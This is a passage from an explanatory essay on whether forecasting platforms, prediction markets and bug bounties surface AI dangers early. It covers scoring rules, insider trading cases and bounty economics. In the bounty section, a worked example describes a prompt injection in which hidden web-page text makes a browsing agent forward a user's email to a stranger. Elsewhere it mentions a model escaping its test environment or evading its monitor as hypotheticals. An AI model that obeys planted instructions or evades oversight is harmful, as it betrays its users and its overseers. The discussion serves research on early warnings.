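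Hiding the crowd forecast addresses a different problem, which is that the crowd is hard to beat and forecasters could do well by copying it. Metaculus (2022) calculated that in one tournament a simple program that copied the crowd on every question would have come first and taken around 15% of the prize money. The site began hiding the crowd forecast in November 2021, and for some time it based prizes only on coverage during the hidden days. This rewarded speed very strongly, because a forecaster who joined after the hidden period, like B, could win no money, however good the late evidence was. Hiding the forecast also has a drawback for the public, who can't see the crowd's view in the first days of a question.

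Since March 2024, Metaculus has divided prize money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total peer score, and anyone with a negative total gets nothing. Metaculus says that squaring encourages people to forecast early and to answer every question. In a tournament consisting only of the example above, A's prize would be about 13 times B's, even though A's score is less than four times B's. Metaculus considers the method essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions. AI questions may not be very independent, since one surprising model can settle a dozen of them at once, but Metaculus gives less weight to questions it finds highly correlated.

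### Why forecasters keep their reasons to themselves

If A posts 70% among several hundred forecasters, the crowd's median barely moves. If A also explains the forecast and convinces everyone by day 10, A has no advantage from that day on and finishes with a score of 8.5 instead of 85. A earns points for being right while others are wrong, so a warning that convinces them stops A from earning more.

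Sempere and Lawsen found signs that forecasters understood this. In a Metaculus tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes, the organisers eventually required at least three comments from each participant. One of the site's ten best forecasters said they had commented less over time "due to realizing that it's better for me not to share". Half of the top ten had commented on 6% or fewer of the questions they forecast, though one had commented on 60%. Sempere and Lawsen noted that people can still learn something from a forecast without a comment. When a forecaster with a strong record posts 100% without explanation, others may guess that this person has private information. But someone deciding whether to stop a training run needs to know what that information is.

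They also showed that prizes for the top few places encourage people to distort their forecasts. In a simulated tournament with five questions and 30 other players, a forecaster who knew the true odds finished in the top three 13.5% of the time by reporting them honestly and 17.3% of the time by distorting two answers. Metaculus has since partly addressed this by dividing the prize money among everyone with a high enough positive score, so finishing just outside the top few means losing less money. It also credits Sempere with first suggesting the idea behind peer scores. But because peer scores add up to zero, helping a rival still lowers a forecaster's own score, so the objection about sharing information still applies.

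Sempere and Lawsen proposed paying people partly for the accuracy of the whole crowd. This works only if the score itself is the payment, so a sponsor can't fix the prize fund in advance. They also suggested multiplying the scores of people who write useful comments. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 169 experts and superforecasters, rewarded written arguments that improved other participants' forecasts, which is closer to paying for a warning than anything in the peer score.

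### Dangers that don't fit a question

A platform can score a forecast only if someone thought of the question in advance and its wording still applies when the answer is due. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which 421 people forecast events in 2025. One question was whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for its models' ability to persuade people. OpenAI dropped that category in April, so the question could not be scored.

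A question's wording can also narrowly exclude a relevant event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey, closed on 10 June, that asked AI experts and superforecasters when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median answer gave even odds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released them. A forecaster who had expected drastic government action within weeks would have received no credit for it, despite understanding the situation better than almost anyone.

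Deadlines cause a similar problem. The Metaculus question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, about a set of very hard mathematics problems, resolved no. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). A forecaster who had been confident of a yes lost points even though AI passed 85% less than nine months after the deadline.

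Many of the most important dangers are also years away. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. At an interest rate of 5%, a $100 prize paid in 25 years is worth about $30 today. People who forecast for points discount the future too. Sempere and Lawsen quote a leading forecaster on another platform who expected to earn a lot of points if the US government sued a big technology company soon. If it didn't, the question would take about five years to resolve, and the forecaster expected not to care about the score by then.

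In the worst catastrophes there may be nobody left to pay, or nothing to spend the money on. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of disaster is $p$, and a payment is worth only $w$ times as much after a disaster as it would be otherwise. Under a proper scoring rule, this person does best by stating

$$\frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}.$$

With $p$ at 10% and $w$ at one tenth, the best answer is about 1.1%. If money is worthless after the disaster, the best answer is zero, whatever the forecaster believes. The old Good Judgment Open rule produced the opposite error. It counted an early yes 26 times as much as it should have, and with $w$ at 26, the same formula gives a forecaster who believes 10% a best answer of 74%.

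### Paying before the outcome is known

One reply is to score people against a later forecast instead of against the event. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market of this kind. Participants arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and make one of their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. The last few participants receive a flat fee, and everyone before them receives a payment for moving the market towards the final forecast. If the final forecast is $r$, a person who moves the market from $q_0$ to $q_1$ receives

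$$r \ln\frac{q_1}{q_0} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}.$$

Suppose someone sees a sign of danger and raises a market's forecast from 2% to 7.5%. That person earns 0.73 if later participants bring more bad news and the market closes at 57%, and loses 0.03 if they bring reassurance and it closes at 2%. The gain or loss is settled when the market closes, which may be decades before any danger arrives.

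The flat fee exists because someone who forecasts near the end could profit by misleading the final participant. If someone lies earlier, enough independent evidence arrives afterwards to correct the lie. Srinivasan and colleagues proved that honest reporting is then an equilibrium, provided that participants start from the same beliefs, update them rationally and hold conditionally independent signals. An ordinary prediction market already encourages people to speak promptly under much the same conditions, so the design offers little help where two people hold complementary facts. It also takes the order of arrival as given, so it doesn't settle whether people would forecast early if they could choose when. In other equilibria, everyone ignores their evidence and repeats the same number. These pay nothing, which makes them less tempting, but trials of related schemes have had mixed results.

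For early warnings, the greater worry is that the whole pool of participants may be wrong in the same direction. Suppose one participant correctly estimates a 20% risk when the market is at 2%, but the others are unconvinced and the market closes at 2%. The participant who was right loses 0.15.

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked people to forecast a panel's opinion. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced the institute's monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and technologists, alongside superforecasters and the public. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), one question asks when more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning roughly AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals at almost all non-physical work. This avoids disputes over who decides, but forecasters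 could still wait decades to learn whether they were right, since the median expert's answer was 2050. It is also easy to mistake a forecast of what a panel will think for a forecast of what AI will do. After readers objected to this kind of error, the institute revised its first report and the post that announced it, *Introducing LEAP*.

In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions gave little guidance on whom to believe about distant dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined the first 38 questions to resolve and found almost no correlation between accuracy on them and how likely forecasters thought a catastrophe was by 2100. The most accurate forecasters included both optimists and pessimists.

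### The record on dangerous capabilities

The clearest missed warning comes from biology. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants expected that to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The median expert's forecast therefore implied a yearly risk of about 1.5% rather than 0.3%.

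On the same test, o3 answered 43.8% of questions correctly and human experts averaged 22.1%, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *An Expert Virology Benchmark*. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that models had begun to surpass experts about a year before the test's makers found out. Anyone who ran the right test could have discovered this earlier, but a better scoring rule for forecasters would probably not have revealed it.

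Forecasters can also overestimate AI's effects. A later trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks for reconstructing a virus, some with AI models and some with only the internet. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the result. The median forecast was that 27% of those with AI would complete all three tasks, but only 5.2% did. Of those without AI, 6.6% succeeded, and the difference was not statistically significant. Superforecasters came closest, with a median of 16%, while virologists predicted 40%. Models in mid-2025 could answer an expert's questions but did not make beginners much better at lab work, so anyone who treated the virology test as proof that novices could build viruses would have raised a partly false alarm. Of the 65 forecasters who answered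 again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of epidemic risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

Hacking looks more like the first biology case. The forecasters in Epoch AI's review expected the best AI score on Cybench, a set of professional security exercises, to rise from 35% to 62% during 2025, but it reached 82%. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk to "high", which it did. Some of them had assumed that companies would be reluctant to report dangerous results. They did better on most other benchmarks, and they slightly overestimated progress on one that tests fixing real software bugs.

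Mathematics is less dangerous, but it shows that forecasts can be far too low even a few months before the event. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025. That year, the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that as late as the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters put the chance of AI solving one that year at only 5%. Todd dates the first solution to September.

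The panel's later answers have the same weakness. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, respondents predicted how long a software task AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The panel is revising its views slowly. Over nine months, experts raised their average estimate of AI's importance by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, and superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89.

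Todd, a panel member whose own guesses were also too low, suggests that forecasters underestimated progress because it sped up after 2024. Many of Todd's early forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. Most of these forecasts came from surveys with fixed dates, so they can't show whether a stronger reward for speed would have helped. But most of the forecasters were interpreting public evidence, and rewarding them for answering sooner would not have given them more of it.

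Forecasts have a better record across wider sets of questions. In an older Metaculus analysis of 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, the crowd's average quadratic penalty was 0.207, modestly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. However, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can expect a penalty of 0.21 on an event with a 30% chance. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four platforms. Events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but the researchers found systematic bias in some of the most consequential areas.

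AI forecasters may soon take over much of this work. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, found no significant difference between ten professional forecasters on Metaculus and a team of the ten best AI programs. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) notes that in August, AI programs held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus competition open to both humans and AI programs. A program can update its forecasts all day and answer thousands of questions that no human has time for, which removes the burden that most concerns Metaculus. It could also forecast obscure dangers that would never attract a crowd, if someone thought to ask about them. But Alexander finds that the best AI forecasters have so far underestimated AI progress, just as the best humans have.

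## Can prediction markets draw warnings from people inside AI companies?

An AI company's employees may know about a dangerous model weeks before outside forecasters do, and a prediction market offers them money for trading on what they know. Their trades move the price, which can alert outsiders even if nobody announces anything. Insiders seem to have traded on AI companies' secrets already, but the known trades concerned product launches, search rankings and a chief executive's job.

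### How a trader profits before the outcome is known

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI company announces before the end of the year that it has held back a model because of its hacking ability. The price is 5 cents. An engineer at the company has seen the test results and puts the chance at 40%, so the engineer buys 10,000 contracts for $500. Over the next month other people reach the same estimate, and the price rises to 40 cents. The engineer sells for $4,000 and makes $3,500, whatever the company does afterwards. Holding the contracts until the end of the year would bring the same profit on average, but with a 60% chance of losing the $500.

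The reward for speed is large. If the engineer had waited until the price was 20 cents, the same $500 would have bought 2,500 contracts, and selling at 40 cents would have made a profit of only $500.

The price can reveal the engineer's knowledge because buying pushes it up. Suppose the engineer trades with an automated market maker that uses the logarithmic scoring rule and whose sponsor is prepared to lose up to about $3,000. Moving the price from 5 to 40 cents then takes about 2,540 contracts, which cost $460. Observers can see that someone risked $460 on a danger that traders had thought unlikely. But if the engineer sells straight away, the price returns to 5 cents and the engineer only recovers the $460. To make money before the outcome is known, the engineer needs other people to become convinced and buy too.

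This gives traders a motive to explain themselves that Metaculus forecasters lack, since a trader who has already bought profits when others learn the reason. Some stock market investors, for example, bet that a company's shares will fall and then publish their evidence against it. An employee who did the same would be admitting to both the leak and the trade, so an insider will probably trade without explaining why. A lone insider also has reason to buy slowly, but the economists Holden and Subrahmanyam showed in 1992 that when several insiders know the same thing, competition makes them trade quickly and the price soon reflects what they know.

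### What insiders have traded

Traders now exchange tens of billions of dollars a month on the two largest platforms, Kalshi and Polymarket, according to Parisi's *As prediction markets gain popularity, HR can help dodge risky bets*. In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes the report. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades.

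Polymarket records its trades on a public ledger under pseudonyms, so outsiders can look for patterns. The data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets (accounts on the ledger) as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, bets on the right outcome from 13 wallets with no trading history totaled $309,486. In November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, someone used a new wallet to bet that Altman would return, made more than $16,000, and never traded from that wallet again.

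These patterns are suspicious but don't prove that employees placed the bets. Unusual Whales looked for new accounts making large bets, and some of those will belong to outsiders who guessed well. To judge how strong the browser evidence is, one would also need to know how many new wallets bet on the wrong outcome.

In the largest case, federal prosecutors in New York charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering on 27 May 2026. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that he risked about $2,754,092 on Polymarket between 15 October and 4 December 2025 and made about $1.2 million. He bet on Google's "Year in Search", an annual list of the most popular searches. According to *Prediction Market "Insider Trading" Revisited*,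 by the law firm Sidley, the complaints allege that he first backed the rapper Kendrick Lamar as the most-searched person, then switched to the singer d4vd when Google's internal data changed. He allegedly removed the account's username after online observers began to guess that it belonged to a Google insider.

None of these reports describes a bet on a safety test, a dangerous capability or a misaligned model, though the fired OpenAI employee's trades remain unknown. The closest is the bet on Altman's return, but the dispute was already public by then. Even the browser trades gave the public less than two days' notice of something OpenAI was about to announce anyway.

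The most likely reason is that insiders can make little money betting on safety questions. An insider can make a large profit only if many other people are betting on the same question, and far more people bet on celebrities and product launches than on the results of safety evaluations. In the sponsored market above, the engineer who moves the price to 40 cents gains $2,079 if the announcement comes and loses $460 if it doesn't. With a 40% chance of the announcement, the average gain is $556, and few well-paid engineers would risk their job for that.

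### The law and the platforms' rules in late 2026

They might also risk prison. The commodities fraud charge against Spagnuolo carries up to 10 years, and the other two carry up to 20 years each. Prosecutors brought the commodities fraud charge under Rule 180.1, an anti-fraud rule of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures and swaps. They argue that Spagnuolo broke a duty to Google by trading on its confidential information.

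Wire fraud is harder to prove, because prosecutors must show that the information was the employer's property. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the conviction of Nathaniel Chastain, a former executive of the online marketplace OpenSea, who had traded on advance knowledge of which digital collectibles its homepage would feature. The court held that confidential information counts as property only if it has commercial value to the business. Sidley notes that the complaint against Spagnuolo therefore describes at length the value of the search rankings to Google.

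The commodities charge avoids the property question but raises the question of whether the contracts were "swaps". The CFTC's authority here depends on the federal definition of swaps, which is broad enough to include some contracts on events with economic consequences. In September, Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the case. As Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) recounts, they argued that the bets were not swaps, that US law doesn't reach a foreigner betting on a foreign platform, and that the information had no commercial value to Google. A Panama-based entity nominally runs Polymarket's main market, which the US bans.

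Courts have not settled whether event contracts are swaps. In November, a federal judge in Manhattan ruled that sports contracts on the platform Novig are not (Tupikova, 2026, *Novig Contracts Are Not Swaps, New York Judge Rules*). Prosecutors accuse Gannon Van Dyke, a soldier, of using classified information to make more than $400,000 by betting on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro (ABC News, 2026, *Tentative trial date set for soldier who allegedly made $400,000*). By October, they were arguing that the Maduro contracts are swaps and calling them "inherently economic" (Tupikova, 2026, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*). The judge in Van Dyke's case left the question for the trial, which was about to open in early December (Tupikova, 2026, *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*).

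Sidley thinks the argument that these contracts are swaps is stronger in the Van Dyke case than in Spagnuolo's, because removing Maduro could affect oil prices while the search rankings mostly affect Google. By the same reasoning, a contract on whether an AI model will break into other companies' systems looks more like a swap than a contract on a celebrity's popularity. So an insider may get into more legal trouble for trading on a serious danger than for trading on trivia.

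Platforms have become stricter too. In February Kalshi suspended Artem Kaptur, an editor for the YouTube creator MrBeast who had traded about $4,000 on markets about MrBeast. It also fined him $20,000 (Roberts, 2026, *Kalshi cofounder levels off-color remark at MrBeast employee caught for insider trading*) and reported the case to federal regulators. According to GBH (2026), this was the first time Kalshi had published the results of such an investigation. In May, Sidley says, a leading platform announced that some users would have to verify their employer before trading in markets with a high risk of insider trading. A new CFTC rule will require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities, and reporting under the rule will begin on 29 January 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*).

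Employers are also restricting how staff use prediction markets. OpenAI forbids staff to use its confidential information for personal gain on these markets. AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026) describes a filing in which Apple restricted their use by employees and contractors.

### Should insiders be free to trade?

Robin Hanson, who devised market scoring rules, has long argued that prediction markets exist to gather information and so should welcome the people who have it. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, similarly praised the site in 2025 because it "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market". Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* contrasts this with Kalshi's statement a few months later that "we ban insider trading".

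The argument has some force for early warnings. An engineer can buy a contract without first persuading a manager, and the purchase risks the engineer's own money, so it is better evidence of a sincere belief than an anonymous post. The trade also reaches the public, unlike an internal memo, which a company can ignore.

The usual objection to insiders trading in these markets is that the information belongs to their employer and they have promised to keep it secret. People can disagree about how much that promise should count when lives are at stake. But a company whose staff can profit from leaks can respond by letting fewer of them see the test results, which would leave fewer people able to give a warning by any route.

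Insider trading also drives away the traders who make a market useful. Someone who sold the engineer 10,000 contracts at 5 cents is down $3,500 when the price reaches 40 cents. People who expect to trade against insiders will offer worse prices or leave, and markets on AI safety already have few traders. A sponsor can cover the losses, as in the example, but then has to pay more to attract better-informed people.

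Manipulating a market that small is cheap. Suppose the engineer has raised the price to 40 cents, and somebody at the company wants to push it back down to 5. If the chance of an announcement is 40%, this costs $556 on average, which is trivial for an AI company. In 2009 Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued that a manipulator can make a market more accurate, because the money the manipulator is willing to lose attracts informed traders. But the people who know most about a secret test are employees, and the law, the platform and the company all forbid them to trade.

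Outsiders also can't tell from a price what a trader saw. A jump from 5 to 40 cents might mean that a model escaped from its test environment, that a regulator wrote to the company, or that one gambler is overconfident. A security team needs to know which systems to protect, and the price doesn't help with that.

The contract's wording can make the price fall when it should rise. The contract in the example pays only if the company announces that it has held back a model. An engineer who knows that the model is dangerous and that managers have decided to release it without disclosing the danger would profit by betting against the announcement. That bet would lower the price, and an outsider would take the fall as good news.

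### Traders who can affect the outcome

Employees and managers can often influence the event they are betting on. Managers in the example could push the price down and then prevent any announcement before the end of the year, turning the expected loss of $556 into a certain gain of $460. An engineer who had bet that an accident would happen would lose money by preventing it.

Chakraborty and Das, in *Trading On A Rigged Game*, studied a market with two traders who jointly decide the outcome. Alice and Bob each receive a private signal of 0 or 1. Alice trades first, and Bob may then trade or stay out. Each then casts a vote of 0 or 1, and the contract pays the average of the two votes. If Bob stays out, he votes according to his signal. A person who trades casts whichever vote pays them more. A vote stands for anything a person does that affects the result, such as finishing a piece of software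 on time.

If Bob is likely to trade, the two in effect collude. In a market that uses the logarithmic rule and opens at 50%, for example, Alice moves the forecast to 20%, Bob moves it to zero, and both vote 0. Alice earns $\ln(0.8/0.5) \approx 0.47$ and Bob earns $\ln(1/0.8) \approx 0.22$. Alice stops at 20% because if she went any lower, Bob would earn more by moving the forecast back to 50% and voting 1, which would make the average vote one half. The final forecast is exactly right only because the traders made it come true, and Bob's own evidence had no effect on it.

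If Bob is likely to stay out, Alice has to predict his honest vote, and her final forecast is the outcome she expects. The required likelihood depends on the scoring rule. When Alice has no idea which signal Bob received, the logarithmic rule gives an informative forecast only if Bob has a more than 80% chance of staying out. The quadratic rule gives one only if he is certain to stay out.

So a market on a company's safety record is more trustworthy when most of the people who determine that record don't trade in it, but those people often have the best information. The Van Dyke case shows this overlap, because Van Dyke helped plan the operation (Fisher 2026, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*). Prosecutors accuse the soldier of using secrets, not of changing the operation to win a bet, but somebody with that much money at stake would have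 had a reason to change it.

The prospect of people profiting from disasters has stopped a market from opening before. In 2003 DARPA, the US military's research agency, dropped its planned Policy Analysis Market on events abroad after the press caricatured it as "terrorism futures". US law lets the CFTC prohibit contracts that involve terrorism, assassination or war if it finds them contrary to the public interest. In June 2026, the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) proposed a rule on when a contract "involves" such an activity. A market on whether terrorists will use AI to build a weapon might therefore never open on a US exchange.

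Small stakes in a prediction market reduce the temptation to cause harm, but they also reduce the reward for revealing it. If a market offered enough money to make an engineer risk their career to reveal a danger, it would also give that engineer a strong reason to let the accident happen.

### Markets inside companies

A company can avoid several of these problems by running its own market, in which staff trade for small prizes and only colleagues see the prices. The employer has given permission, so nobody breaks a duty by trading. The prizes are too small to make sabotage worthwhile, and a manager or board member who sees an odd price can ask what caused it. Chakraborty and Das also point out that some of the people who affect a product launch would not normally trade in the company's market on the launch date, so the price is more likely to reflect what traders believe.

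Ordinary companies have run internal prediction markets with some success. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz, 2015) studied markets at Google, Ford and an anonymous maker of basic materials, and found that they beat the forecasts of the companies' own experts, reducing average squared error by up to 25%. *Prediction Markets* (Justin Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) describes an older experiment that is closer to an early warning, in which traders in an internal market at Siemens correctly predicted that a software project would miss its deadline while the company's planning tools still showed that it could be met. Presumably some staff knew the work was behind and had not said so, or had said so without effect.

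That is only one project, and a late delivery is a common event that many employees can see coming. Only two or three people may know about a dangerous capability, and a market can't draw out what its traders don't know. Engineers who hold complementary facts may still gain by waiting for each other. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that traders at Google were too optimistic about outcomes that would be good for the company, though the bias shrank as they gained experience. An AI company's staff might be similarly slow to believe bad news about their own model, and they would get less practice because serious dangers are rare.

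An internal prediction market would probably work best on questions that are answered within weeks, such as whether an outside assessor will find, before a model's release, that it evades its monitor. The company could bar the people who run that test from trading. It could also show the market price to the board's safety committee as well as to managers, since managers may prefer not to act on it. The company would need to protect traders' identities, because employees who fear retaliation for speaking up will also fear it for betting.

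A public market could admit insiders on similar terms. An AI company could let staff bet up to, say, $100 on a list of safety questions. The platform, which already checks some users' employers, could publish the employees' average forecast separately. Outsiders would then know that a change came from people with access to the model, and the low limit would leave employees little to gain from sabotage. The company would have to agree in advance, though, and could withdraw permission just when the forecast became embarrassing.

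## Do bug bounties bring AI flaws to light sooner?

A bug bounty pays outside researchers for details that a market price leaves out, such as which product has a flaw and how to trigger it. Companies usually pay only the first person to report each flaw, so researchers have much more reason to hurry when they expect competition. AI companies make their largest payments for security faults, not for dangerous behaviour by their models.

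### From discovery to payment

Suppose a researcher, Dana, discovers that text hidden on a web page can make an AI company's browsing agent forward a user's email to a stranger. Security researchers call this prompt injection, because the model follows instructions an attacker has planted in something it reads. Dana checks which products and types of flaw the company's bug bounty covers, then sends the company a private report with steps for reproducing the attack.

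*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google handles such a report. Security engineers assess its quality and the flaw's severity and impact, then pass any real problem to the team responsible for the product. Most reports give the product team nothing to fix, and some describe the same underlying problem as another report. Google publishes a table of maximum payments, but its reviewers decide the final amount. They may add a bonus for a well-prepared report or deduct money if the attack works only in limited circumstances. In 2023 Google paid 632 researchers from 68 countries.

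Under the first-report rule, Dana gets nothing if someone else has already reported the flaw. Suppose the bounty is $5,000 and there is a 10% chance each week that another researcher will report it. If she waits four weeks, her expected payment falls to $5,000 × 0.9⁴, or about $3,280. If the weekly chance is only 1%, it is still about $4,800. This is like the discounting described earlier, except that the rate depends on Dana's rivals. The rule gives Dana the most reason to report quickly when someone else would soon have reported the flaw anyway, and almost none when she is the only person who knows about it.

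A new bounty can bring in reports very quickly. *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'* (Pringle, 2023) reported that researchers found 14 flaws within 24 hours of OpenAI opening its security bounty. ChatGPT had already been public for months, so some researchers may have known about a flaw and waited for a reason to report it. Alternatively, the flaws may just have been easy to find.

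### When holding a flaw back pays better

Companies pay more for severe flaws, which can be a reason to wait. Suppose Dana's flaw would earn $1,000 alone, but $30,000 if she could combine it with a second flaw that let an attacker take over the company's servers. She has a 5% chance of finding the second flaw within a month, and there is a 20% chance that somebody else will report the first one in that time and leave her with nothing. If she reports now, the company will probably fix the first flaw and she can't combine it with anything. If she waits, she can expect

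$$0.8 \times (0.05 \times 30{,}000 + 0.95 \times 1{,}000) = 1{,}960$$

dollars, nearly twice as much. Reporting at once becomes the better choice only if the chance of somebody beating her to it is above 59%. The two flaws are informational complements, and as in a prediction market, complements favour waiting. A company could weaken this incentive by promising Dana a further payment if anyone later shows that her flaw is part of a more serious attack.

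She could also sell the flaw to someone else. *Enter the Hydra* (Breidenbach, Daian and colleagues, 2018) noted that serious flaws could fetch ten to a hundred times the bounty on grey markets. At the time, Apple paid at most $200,000, while the broker Zerodium reportedly offered $1.5 million for certain ways of breaking into an iPhone. An honest researcher also has to trust the company, which won't pay before it has seen the flaw and could refuse to pay afterwards.

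Breidenbach and colleagues studied how to make disclosing a flaw in a smart contract more profitable than using it to steal. Smart contracts are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain (a shared public ledger). They propose running several independently written versions of a program side by side. If an input makes the versions disagree, the program stops and automatically pays a bounty to whoever supplied that input. To steal the money, a hacker has to find an input that makes every version fail in the same way.

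A hacker who has broken one version can claim the bounty or stay silent and try to break the rest. Let $g$ be the number of times more common it is for an input to break at least one version than to break them all undetected. Let $\alpha$ be the speed at which honest researchers find flaws, relative to the hacker. If the hacker gets nothing when somebody else claims first, disclosure pays better as long as

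$$\text{bounty} > \frac{\text{money in the contract}}{\alpha g + 1}.$$

Breidenbach and colleagues used data from an old NASA experiment to calculate an average $g$ of 4,400 for three versions of a program. If the contract held $10 million and honest researchers were as fast as the hacker, a bounty of about $2,300 would be enough. If the versions tended to share the same mistakes and $g$ were only 10, the bounty would have to be more than $900,000.

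On a public blockchain, though, the hacker may lose nothing by waiting, because they can watch for somebody else's claim and pay a higher fee to have their own processed first. Breidenbach and colleagues call this bug withholding. The hacker gets the contract's whole balance if the search succeeds and the bounty if it doesn't, so only a bounty larger than the balance would make disclosure worthwhile.

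Their remedy, Submarine Commitments, hides the claim. A researcher sends a deposit to what looks like an ordinary new address, and later reveals a secret key proving that the payment was a claim on the bounty. By then the hacker is too late, unless the hacker has already been paying deposits too. For a $100,000 bounty, a week of competition and a 25-minute limit for revealing each claim, Breidenbach and colleagues calculate that a deposit of $278 makes this strategy unprofitable. Covering the whole week would take about 400 deposits and cost around $111,000.

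Ordinary company bounties already have part of this protection, because reports are private and someone withholding a flaw can't see that a rival is about to report it. Automatic payment is much harder to copy. A computer can check whether two versions of a program agree, but a person usually has to judge whether a model's behaviour is dangerous, so Dana has to reveal what she knows before she hears the decision.

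### Do larger bounties bring earlier reports?

In July 2024 Google roughly tripled its top payment for flaws in its most important systems, from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months from July. Their data cover 957 flaws reported by 487 researchers. The total number of flaws reported each month rose by about 13, or 37%, but the team could not show that the higher payments caused this.

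The evidence is stronger for the most valuable reports. Those that reviewers marked as exceptionally good rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, while the average payment for them rose from about $5,100 to $13,000. There were also three more reports a month of flaws in the most important systems. Two other Google bounties that had not changed their payments had no significant increase in reports of any type of flaw. But reports of flaws that reviewers rated high or critical in severity rose by only 55%, even though the average payment for them more than tripled.

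Wang and colleagues didn't measure how long a flaw had existed before somebody reported it. If the number of serious flaws is limited, finding more of them each month should bring some to light sooner. Although the number of newcomers hardly changed, a few were unusually productive, and Wang and colleagues suggest that some may have moved from other bounties. If so, flaws at other companies may have gone unnoticed for longer.

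The study also distinguishes professionals, who look for flaws to earn money, from people who come across them while using a product. For the second group, the payment must be enough to make writing a report worthwhile, but raising it further has little effect. An ordinary user who sees an AI model do something strange is in the second group, so a short, easy form might produce more warnings than a bigger prize.

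Researchers who expect payments to rise have another reason to wait. OpenAI raised its highest security bounty from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. It raised payments again in November 2026. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the midpoints of the payment ranges for medium, high and critical flaws had more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product can now earn $30,000 before bonuses, and an exceptional one can earn $100,000.

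OpenAI also applied the new rates to reports awaiting payment, and promised to make up the difference for bounties it had awarded in the previous 30 days. If researchers expect the same treatment next time, they will have less reason to hold reports back, though anyone paid more than a month before an increase would still get only the old rate. Bonuses for a reliable demonstration of the attack may delay Dana's report by a week while she prepares the demonstration, but the delay is useful if it helps engineers fix the flaw faster. The first-report rule discourages her from taking much longer.

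All of Google's data predate the widespread use of AI tools in bug hunting. Some programmes have since restricted who can take part. GitHub, for example, split its bounty into public and private schemes after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

### Fast to the developer, slow to the public

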